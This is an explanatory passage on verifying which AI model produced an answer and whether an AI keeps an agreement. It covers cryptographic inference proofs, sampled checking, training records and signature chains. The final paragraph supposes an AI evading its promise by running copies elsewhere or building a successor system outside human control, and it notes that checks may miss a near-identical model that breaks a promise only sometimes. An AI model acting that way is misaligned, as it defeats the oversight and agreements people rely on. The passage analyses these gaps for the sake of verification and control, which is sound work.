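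Cryptographic proofs can show which model produced an answer without relying on trusted hardware, but they are slow. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a proof for a model the size of LLaMA-2 takes hundreds to thousands of seconds for each word or piece of a word. At 300 seconds each, a 500-word answer would take nearly two days to prove.

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) cut the time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a random sample of the computation. The provider first commits to a complete record of its calculations, so it can't alter the record after learning which entries the client will check. The method depends on models leaving different records when they behave differently, so it may offer less protection against a model that is almost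 identical to the disclosed one and differs only in when it breaks a promise.

An agreement also has to hold when the AI changes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes recording the steps of further training so that a client can recompute some of them and detect tampering. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests linking each new model to its predecessor with a chain of signatures. Such a chain would let people trace where a later version came from, but they would still need to know whether that version would keep the agreement.

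Copies are harder to account for. People can use a hash to identify the model on a computer they check, but not to detect a copy running elsewhere. The copy could break the agreement while the original kept it. The AI could also build a new system with different code and let it do what the AI had promised not to do. The promise would have to cover every copy and successor, and people would need some way to find them or to prove that the AI can't create any outside their control. They might manage this while the AI runs only on their own computers, but the bargain would let it expand far beyond those computers.
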